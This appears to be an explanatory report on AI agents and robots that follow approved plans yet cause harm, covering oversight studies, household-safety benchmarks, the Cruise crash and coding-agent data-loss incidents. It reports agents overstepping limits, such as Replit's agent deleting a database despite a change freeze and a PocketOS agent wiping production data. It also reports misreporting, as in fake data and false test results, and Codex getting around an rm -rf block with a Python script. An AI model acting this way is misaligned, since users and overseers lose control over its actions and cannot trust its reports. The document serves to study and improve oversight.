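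The currency task shows how a plan can look right and fail. The assistant could turn each main step into only one action. This plan put both trades into a single step, so one trade never happened. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan's text mentioned both trades and read well. Nobody got a correct result when they couldn't edit the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got one.

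Editing did not improve calibration overall, and it slightly lowered the average quality of the plans because some participants made correct plans worse. Approving individual actions helped more on the trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could see and correct that choice, success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result.

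#### When the checks pass and the work is wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Although the instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant said of the checks, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

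In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, so laziness does not explain most of these failures. But they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them, and a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised what it meant.

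These participants had the full requirements and could read the code. An overseer of the box-pushing robot has a harder job, because the rug appears in neither the plan nor the log. The overall figure of 39% is not a general rate, though, because the researchers planted the defects and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it is a problem for overseers of compliant agents, who may go months without seeing a failure.

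#### Professional developers

Experience with agents does not remove the problem. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for approval. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One practitioner described a plan that relied on connecting systems, which a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was in another team's documentation, and the plan did not mention it. Another said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head".

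Felder and colleagues then built a tool, Waypoint, that displays a plan's assumptions and the evidence for each, and records what the agent could not inspect. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, two coding agents. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale). But their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

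The extra confidence may have been justified, since the developers had improved their plans and three quiz questions measure understanding only crudely. But the study shows that people can become more willing to approve without understanding measurably more. Listing assumptions also helps only with those that the agent or a reader of the plan can identify.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Felder and colleagues interviewed someone who had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Asking for approval only at the end is not clearly better. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 participants, confirmation at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These figures measure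 speed and preference, not whether people caught more harm.

### What an overseer gains from compliance

An overseer would still be unwise to give up on compliance. In the first version of the calculation, compliance removed a risk twice as large as the one that remained. A plan can also keep a robot away from known dangers such as a staircase, but only if the robot follows it.

Compliance also narrows what someone has to examine. A robot that keeps to the four-move plan touches only B1 and the four cells from A1 to A4. A person who walks that route will find the rug, but would have to search the whole room if the robot might go anywhere. Similarly, one practitioner in the Waypoint interviews barely reviewed the finished code and relied on the plan to identify the core parts worth inspecting. That shortcut is only as reliable as the agent's compliance. When Felder and colleagues had agents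 carry out the approved plans, the agents kept 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added with Waypoint, but only 11 of the 18 added with the ordinary planning modes.

Predictable behaviour makes inspections more informative too. Suppose an inspector examines the room after each of 149 runs of the same plan, in similar conditions, and finds no harm. If the true risk of harm were 2% or more per run, the chance of that result would be at most 0.98^149, or just under 5%. The manager has reasonable evidence that the risk is below 2%, at least for harms the inspector would notice. If the robot did something different each time, the manager could infer much less about the next run from the same 149 inspections.

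When an inspector does find harm, knowing that the robot complied helps diagnose the cause. If there is dirt on the rug and the log matches the plan, the manager knows that making the robot follow its plans more strictly won't help, and can look for what the model leaves out.

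## Robots that carry out valid plans and cause harm

In a simulator, a program can check the scene after every action and count how often a robot reaches its goal but does harm along the way. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks, such as fires, electric shocks and contaminated food. At each step, a vision-language model receives pictures of the room, the instruction and a list of its earlier actions, then picks one of 18 skills for the robot to carry out, such as OPEN or WIPE.

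### Task goals and safety conditions

Each scenario has a task goal, which is the final state the user asked for, and a separate list of safety conditions. Each safety condition is triggered by a particular action. About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution, which the evaluation program checks just before the trigger action. The rest call for tidying up afterwards, such as turning off a stove the robot has turned on. A run counts towards the safe success rate only if it achieves the task goal and meets every triggered condition.

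The timing matters because a later action can hide an earlier harm. In one example, the robot has to put an apple on a plate, and opening the cabinet reveals that the plate is stained. If the robot puts the apple on the plate and then wipes off the stains, a check of the final state alone would pass the run. IS-Bench fails it because the plate has to be clean before the apple goes on it.

Suppose instead that the robot has to fill a mug with water, and an electric blender is standing in the sink. With the benchmark's skills, a plan could look like this:

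1. TOGGLE_ON(sink)
2. FILL_WITH(mug, sink)
3. TOGGLE_OFF(sink)

The mug ends up full, so the plan meets the task goal. It also follows the benchmark's rule about turning off taps after use. But it breaks another rule, which prohibits the robot from using water near electrical appliances, because the blender is still in the sink at step 2. A safe plan would first switch off the blender and move it to the counter. If the goal mentions only the mug, a planner that minimizes steps will choose the dangerous plan, as with the rug.

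The safety conditions can have gaps too. Lu and colleagues list filling, pouring and spreading as the triggers for the water rule. If the robot soaked a cloth under the same tap, it would use none of these skills, so the plan would count as safe unless somebody had added a trigger for that task.

GPT-4o suggested safety principles for the benchmark, and people removed risks that were very rare or hard to simulate, leaving 30. Nine of these were too difficult to express as formal conditions, including drying a floor after cleaning it and opening a window after using volatile chemicals. For those nine, the researchers check only whether the model mentions the risk before it starts work, so a robot that left a floor wet could still count as a safe success.

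### Success and safe success

Lu and colleagues tested each model with three kinds of prompt. One gave a general reminder to consider hazards, another told the model to identify risks before planning, and the third stated the safety conditions. Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the safe success rate, in percent.

| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Conditions given |
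|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 / 33.8 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.3 / 65.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 45.3 |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in more than half of the tasks it completed. It met 81.5% of the triggered conditions that called for tidying up, but only 16.7% of those that called for precautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what to tidy up from its list of past actions, but has to notice something in the room to take a precaution.

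Asking models to identify risks first raised the share of triggered safety conditions they met by about 9.3 percentage points on average and lowered task success by 9.4 points. The effect on the safe success rate, a separate measure, varied by model. GPT-4o's rate didn't change, because the model met more conditions but finished far fewer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by ten points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by five.

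Giving the models the conditions worked much better and doubled GPT-4o's safe success rate. So the stronger models could usually respect a condition they were given, but often didn't recognise on their own that it applied. An overseer can therefore gain a lot by adding known hazards to the instructions.

### Do newer models close the gap?

The models in that table are all old now. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 243 harder household tasks. Its scenes contain an average of 12 potential hazards and 96 objects, compared with about two hazards and eight objects in IS-Bench.

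The test also leaves out perception. The model reads a description of every relevant object, including whether a plate is dirty or a spoon is made of metal, and writes the whole plan in one go. A text-based simulator then carries out the plan, checking for hazards before each action and again at the end. In one task, the robot has to microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it. The microwave contains a metal spoon, one of the plates is dirty and one of the potatoes has expired. Every task has at least one safe plan.

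The table shows results for five of the nine models. "Plain" means the prompt included example plans from scenes without hazards. For the last column, the researchers tried adding example plans that avoid hazards, written safety guidelines, and a step in which the model reviews its own plan. The column gives each model's best result.

| Model | Success, plain | Safe success, plain | Best safe success |
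|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Newer models have narrowed the gap between success and safe success, but only when given safety aids. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was 58 percentage points with the plain prompt and 12 with all the aids. The guidelines summarised the dataset's own hazards, so the best results partly show what a model can do after it has been given a list of the dangers. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

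Gemini seems to have done poorly with the plain prompt because it often failed to take hazards into account when asked to make breakfast, even though it could identify most of them when asked about them directly. When Farag and colleagues showed it single actions and asked whether each was safe, it recognised 99.2% of the unsafe ones. If it had caught each of 12 hazards independently at that rate, about 91% of its plans (0.992¹²) would have been free of hazards, but only 37.5% were.

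For Qwen3-32B, the same calculation suggests a different explanation, that small error rates add up over a long task. The model recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions, which would make 36% of its plans hazard-free, not far above the 28.0% it achieved. The calculation is rough, because hazards aren't independent and a robot can avoid some of them by choosing a different plate.

#### A second model as a guard

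If models overlook hazards while planning, a separate model could check each action before the robot takes it. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this. Each model receives a picture of the scene and a proposed action, and reports whether the action is risky and why. The test set has 329 real-world cases, including harmless actions near a hazard. For example, if a plant is above a power strip, watering the plant is risky but moving the power strip away is not.

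Neither the trained guards nor the general-purpose models did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best, with 58.4% of cases right, and the larger of the two guards got 54.3%. On a balanced sample of the cases, people got 85.6% right and GPT-5.1 got 55.5%, little better than guessing.

Many of the errors were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. On tasks from IS-Bench, it caught about 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. A person who got three or four false alarms for every correct warning would probably start to ignore all the warnings.

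A guard can also check only what is in the image. Choi and colleagues give the example of a lit stove outside the camera's view. The guard would approve an action near that stove for much the same reason that a validator approves pushing a box over a rug.

A good score on one of these benchmarks shouldn't count as evidence of general safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Those benchmarks covered risks such as deliberate misuse and hidden malicious instructions, so the finding may not apply to household hazards. It is still a reason to be cautious about Gemini 3 Pro's lead on CAPSafe.

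### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The following January, Cruise (2024) filed a report of an investigation into the accident with the California Public Utilities Commission, including a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

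A human driver caused the initial collision. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's when the driver's Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published timelines. The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
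| −4.8 | The Cruise car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
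| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

#### The wrong picture and the prescribed response

The collision detection system worked out where an impact occurred by looking up the positions of nearby objects just before contact. It relied on lidars, sensors that measure distance with lasers. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was in their view, so the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

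Because of this error, the car followed its programmed response to a side collision, which was to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. For a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place and the car drove on. The analysis in Cruise's filing identifies the wrong impact location as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

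The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. Like "box in A4", this goal describes where the car should end up and omits what might happen on the way. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could look at the scene. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their permission to move again.

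Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. NHTSA (2023), the American road safety regulator, describes the problem as a subsystem that may wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. The same behaviour was built into the whole fleet. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimates that all 950 units it covers had the defect.

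#### What the model lacked

The collision detection system sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right. Parts of the published analysis are redacted, but the rest lists no category for a person underneath the car. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them.

The software had also failed earlier to consider that the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. It checked only whether either would get in the car's way. Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided hitting her, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman treats the pedestrian stopped in traffic,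 and then the collision itself, as warnings that the car should have acted on.

The car stopped dragging her only because her legs made a wheel slip. The software detected that the wheel speeds no longer matched and stopped the car, without detecting that anyone was there. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. This check would not have helped if she had been caught in a way that left the wheels turning normally.

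#### How far the case fits

The accident is a real example of a machine carrying out a prescribed response based on a wrong picture of what had happened. An auditor who compared the car's log with the rule for side impacts would have found that the car had followed the rule. The same log could have come from a minor side collision after which pulling over would have been sensible.

The case fits less well in other respects. The published documents don't describe a symbolic planner or a plan validated against a domain model, and the software used deep learning to make predictions about other road users. More importantly, the immediate cause was a wrong value for a variable that the software already had. With the right value, the vehicle would have made an emergency stop, and the lack of a category for a person underneath probably wouldn't have mattered.

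The false assurance that followed also had a different source. Cruise's communications staff misjudged the event because their record of it was incomplete, whereas the log of the box-pushing robot contains every move. Shortly after midnight, the staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They didn't yet know that the car had moved again. An engineer found the second movement in the technical data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

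### Missing variables, wrong readings and failed movements

An investigator can separate these causes by asking whether the harm would still have occurred if every sensor reading had been right and every movement had gone as planned. The box would still have dirtied the rug, so that harm comes from the model or the goal. The Cruise car would have made an emergency stop, so the dragging comes mainly from perception, along with an error in the map. If a robot drops a plate because its grip slips, the cause is a failed movement, and a better model of the kitchen or a better camera might not have helped.

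The three benchmarks cover these causes unevenly:

| Cause of harm | IS-Bench | CAPSafe | EMBGuard's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody represented the harmful feature | No | No | No |
| The feature is represented, but the task doesn't mention the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot misperceives the scene | Yes, mixed with other causes | No | Yes, mixed with other causes |
| A movement fails | No | No | No |

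All three benchmarks can count only hazards that somebody thought of and labelled. They measure whether a model can supply a safety condition missing from its instructions, which is useful because a model that does this well might also notice the rug. But they can't show how much harm comes from features that their designers also overlooked, so a robot could reach a 100% safe success rate on IS-Bench and still leave wet floors behind.

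CAPSafe gives the clearest evidence about hazards that the task doesn't mention, because the model reads an accurate description of the scene. IS-Bench doesn't separate failures to see a hazard from failures to recognise its importance. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the visible objects in the images, models identified 13.5 percentage points more of the risks on average, so poor perception causes part of the problem. The low safe success rates in CAPSafe suggest that better perception alone wouldn't solve it.

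None of the benchmarks tests clumsiness. IS-Bench's formal model gives each action a single, certain result, CAPSafe's simulator updates a written description, and EMBGuard judges an action before anyone carries it out. IS-Bench also simulates only the changes the robot makes, so nobody walks through the kitchen or reaches across the counter while the robot works, and the benchmark includes nothing like the cases of the boy in Moscow or the pedestrian in San Francisco.

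## Software agents that carry out approved plans and cause harm

A coding agent works in folders, databases and cloud accounts, but the person who approves its plan often sees little more than the text of its commands. The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on facts not shown in that text.

### What stands in for the domain model

Few software agents have a domain model written in PDDL. Tool descriptions supply some of the same information by stating what each tool does and which arguments it takes. The agent's assumptions about files and accounts come mostly from earlier commands and their output, and are held in its context, the text that its language model reads at each step. The list of steps that the user approves relies on both the tool descriptions and these assumptions.

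*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a typical cycle in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, validates it and runs the tool. Validation usually includes checking the action against a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. For a tool that moves files, the schema might require two pieces of text, a source and a destination. Any two file paths would pass, whether or not the destination exists. Soteria's tool contracts can require that the destination exist, which a list of types can't do.

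Xu also describes a growing practice of separating planning from execution. One component proposes a plan with explicit constraints and success criteria, another carries it out with tighter permissions, and a person approves the high-impact steps. This limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't correct the planner and the person when they share a wrong belief about the files.

### Moving files into a folder that doesn't exist

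Suppose a user asks an agent on a Windows computer to move three files, a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, into a new folder called "old notes". The user approves a plan to create the folder and then move each file. In the commands below, /Y makes Windows overwrite existing files without a confirmation prompt.

| Command | What the plan predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir old notes` | The folder "old notes" exists | Windows creates two folders, "old" and "notes", and reports no error |
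| `move /Y a.txt "old notes"` | a.txt is in the folder | a.txt becomes a file named "old notes" |
| `move /Y b.txt "old notes"` | b.txt is in the folder | b.txt replaces that file, and the contents of a.txt are lost |
| `move /Y c.txt "old notes"` | c.txt is in the folder | c.txt replaces that file, and the contents of b.txt are lost |

The agent left out the quotation marks in the first command, so Windows read the folder name as two names. The later commands used the right name, but no such folder existed, so Windows treated the destination as a new name for each file. Every move reported success, but each one after the first overwrote the previous file, so moving *n* files destroyed *n* − 1 of them.

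The plan is valid in a domain model because *mkdir* creates the folder that *move* requires. But when the folder is missing, Windows does something else instead of rejecting the move as a validator would.

This failure is easier to catch than the dirty rug, because the plan already mentions the missing folder. Listing the folders after the first command would show that it isn't there. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* suggested an even simpler precaution, which is to end the destination with a backslash. Windows then reports an error if the folder is missing and leaves the file where it is.

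#### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in much this way while trying Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He wanted to move his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", according to a report quoted on Slashdot. According to his later account, summarised in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in and proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. The *mkdir* command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move overwrote the previously moved file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* also records that the moves overwrote all but one file.

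The sequence matches the example, but part of it is a reconstruction. Readers discussing the post on frontpage, a site that displays Hacker News threads, quoted Gupta's caveat that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands worked and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Gemini's output was less definite. According to that output, the *mkdir* command "likely failed silently" and the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". Overwriting is a good explanation of why nobody could find the files, but the output alone doesn't prove it.

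Gupta blames the lack of a check that the folder existed after the agent tried to create it. That check would have been enough here, but a check can also be too narrow. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that they asked the coding agent Codex to move a project folder and then found other files missing from the parent folder. The command in the post deletes the project folder, tests whether that folder still exists, and prints "deleted" if it doesn't. It would also print "deleted" if it had wiped out the whole parent folder. The path in the command contains spaces and sits inside nested quotation marks, so a program may have misread it, but the post doesn't establish the cause. The user recovered the data from backups.

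### A destroy command and the wrong state file

A better-documented accident happened in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online learning community DataTalks.Club, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases in the cloud.

Terraform works rather like a classical planner. An engineer writes down which resources should exist, and a state file records which ones Terraform already manages. *terraform plan* compares the two and lists the changes needed, *terraform apply* makes the changes, and *terraform destroy* removes every resource recorded in the state file. If the state file is wrong, Terraform plans from the wrong starting situation.

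Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform project that ran his course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised keeping the two separate, and he overruled it. The accident then unfolded as follows:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing platform as absent and began to build a second copy. He had expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred, so he stopped the agent.
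2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave the live platform alone. It began removing them individually.
3. He fetched an archive containing the old state file, so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed running *terraform destroy*, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

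The command would have removed the duplicates if it had run before the third step, but it ran afterwards and removed the live database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

A second dependency made the loss worse, because deleting the database also deleted its backups. Grigorev was calm at first about losing the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, because Amazon Web Services (AWS), his cloud provider, backed it up every night. He said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he hadn't known the backups would be deleted too. AWS support staff found a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

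#### How well the accident fits

The agent ran the command that Grigorev had accepted, and the damage occurred because the state file had been swapped. The swap wasn't shown in the command and wasn't part of his reasoning when he accepted it. He told Rootly in an interview that he hadn't known about the swap and didn't blame the agent.

The state file that Terraform read listed the database, however, so the information was in the model and this isn't a pure case of an omitted variable. Terraform normally displays what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", and someone who read that list would probably have stopped. But Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation, and he had also set Claude Code to run commands without asking permission.

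The accident could arguably also be called disobedience, because Grigorev had told the agent not to touch the live platform, and the agent itself had put the old state file in place. But he then accepted a different way of deleting the duplicates, without realising it conflicted with his earlier instruction. An auditor who checked only whether he had authorised *terraform destroy* would have found no violation.

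He based his later precautions on the same diagnosis. He turned on deletion protection for the database, which should block an accidental deletion whichever state file Terraform reads, and he now keeps backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform. He had previously assumed that restoring a backup would work, so a program now restores one every night and runs a query on it. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

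### Permissions, links and variables

The Decoder (February 2026) covered a report that Kiro, a coding tool made by AWS, had deleted and recreated a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage. AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. An article reposted on longform.social quotes an AWS spokesperson who said the user error concerned access rights, not the approved request. The engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had".

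If that is right, the unstated dependency was the engineer's permissions, because Kiro acts with the same permissions as its user. A request that would have been harmless from an account with fewer permissions could then delete a working system. But AWS wouldn't clarify what the engineer had asked for, so outsiders can't judge whether Kiro kept to the request, which makes the case weaker evidence than Grigorev's.

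Links between folders can also hide a dependency. *TechRadar's 48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that leads to another folder. Someone could reasonably approve deleting a temporary folder without knowing that a junction inside it leads to years of work. Whether this accident is the same kind as Grigorev's depends on what the developer had approved.

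Variables in commands cause similar trouble. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine $HOME, a variable that normally refers to the user's main folder, to refer to a temporary folder, and then deleted $HOME by mistake. Sottiaux treats this as the model's error, so it isn't an example of an approved plan causing harm. But a person asked to approve "delete $HOME" would face the same difficulty as Grigorev, because the right answer depends on what the variable refers to when the command runs.

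### When the agent departs from its instructions

In some of the best-known accidents with coding agents, the agent acted outside any approved plan. In April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to the agent's autonomous decision after it misinterpreted a routine task. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database, although he had declared a freeze on changes. According to the Ars Technica report excerpted on Slashdot, it had also produced fake data and false test results.

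Comparing the log with the instructions would reveal the problem in Lemkin's case, because he had forbidden the destructive step. A program that enforced his freeze would have prevented the loss, but the same kind of program would have allowed *terraform destroy* in Grigorev's case, because Grigorev had accepted it. Counting all these accidents together would make strict compliance look like a better remedy than it is.

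It isn't always clear whether an agent has disobeyed its instructions or faithfully followed an incomplete version of them. Li and colleagues describe agents that lose a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when the software summarises a long conversation to make room for more text. The agent then continues without the instruction. The user sees this as disobedience, but the agent may be following every instruction in the text that the language model receives. An auditor would need the original instructions to detect the failure, since the agent's behaviour would match the summary.

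### How often agents miss the context

Accident reports don't show how common these failures are. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that a task is a bad idea. The paper uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's pursuit of the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop with ordinary programs for email, documents and web browsing.

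Each of the three patterns has 30 tasks, and the table gives averages over nine models. "Pursued" means the agent showed an intention to take the undesirable action, and "completed" means it fully carried out that intention.

| Pattern | Example | Pursued | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual reasoning | Post the contents of a text file as a comment, when the file contains a violent threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
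| Assumptions under ambiguity | Run "a script" that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong choice deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or infeasible goals | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Only some of these tasks test omitted context. The text-file task does, because the instruction leaves out what the file contains. An overseer could approve "open the file, copy the text, post it" and later find that the agent had followed every step. The task in which the user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues also tests it, because the document contains private notes too. The two-script task fits partly, since the agent could learn what each script does by opening it, but it also has to guess which one the user meant. In the task about confidential files, the contradiction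 is in the request itself, so no context is missing. This pattern has the highest rate and raises the overall average.

Even the tasks that fit best are easier than the box-pushing task in one respect, because the agent opens the text file that contains the threat. Shayegani and colleagues found agents working out where to click and which keyboard shortcut to use without considering whether to post the text.

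#### How far to trust the figures

Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged the runs. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by one of the agents, and its verdict matched the majority's on 93.75% of them. It caught every case of blind goal-directedness that the researchers identified, but about one in eleven of the cases it reported was a false alarm. If that held for every agent, the overall rate of blind goal-directedness would fall from 80.8% to roughly 73%.

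The choice of tasks matters more, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in everyday use, but it is more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 95.5%. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, pursued bad goals in 88.8% of tasks but completed only 17.7%, mostly because it wasn't capable enough.

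Telling agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context helped some models a lot. When Shayegani and colleagues tried this, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But a model can recognize a danger and still go ahead. When reminded to consider safety, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one.

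All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better. The accidents with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 show that 2026 models can still make destructive mistakes, but a few accidents among millions of users aren't enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

### What a user's approval covers

Coding tools request approval at different points. In the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, the user reads a written plan before the agent changes code. The tool can then request approval again before individual commands. Fortune (2026) reports that users can set when and how often Claude Code checks with them, and can require permission for particular actions. Some programmers choose fewer checks to save time.

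The makers mostly describe approval as control over what the agent may do. AWS told The Decoder that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action". This gives users control over permission, but doesn't guarantee that an authorised action will have only the effects they expect. AWS also traced the outage to an engineer's mistaken belief about access rights, which left the user responsible for knowing what the action depended on. OpenAI similarly emphasised settings when explaining the deleted files. Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access and were running it without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits the files it can reach.

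A user in the Codex forum thread objected that a warning lets a company say "we told you" without making the design safe. The objection has some force, because the tool can often find the missing fact more easily than the user can. Before asking for approval, a program could look up which folder $HOME refers to, whether a destination exists, or how many files a deletion would reach through a junction. Terraform already does something similar by listing resources. But the user may be the only one who knows that a database holds the sole copy of students' work.

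Approving commands by name is a weak safeguard, even when someone reads every request. Grigorev recalled a post about a user who had blocked *rm -rf*, a command that deletes folders, and Codex then wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concluded that an agent working on a test system should have no access to the live one. This separation protects the live system from approved commands as well as from agents that bypass restrictions.

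Frequent requests also use up people's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that reduced interactions with users on 112 routine tasks without lowering the success rate. Fewer interruptions might leave people with more attention for an unusual request. But *terraform destroy* looked routine to Grigorev, so a system that asks only about unusual requests would have to detect that the state file had changed, which he missed.

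## Planning with a model known to be incomplete

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) points out that even domain experts cannot guarantee that a planning model is complete. But the person who writes a model often knows which parts are doubtful, and a planner can account for those doubts before the robot moves. The planner can also avoid changes that nobody requested, or ask permission to make them.

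### Marking the doubtful parts

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the modeller mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Each mark may or may not turn out to be real, so K marks define 2^K candidate models. Each mark also has a weight, which is the modeller's estimate of the probability that it is real, or ½ if the modeller gives no estimate. If the marks are independent, multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of each candidate model. The robustness of a plan π is then

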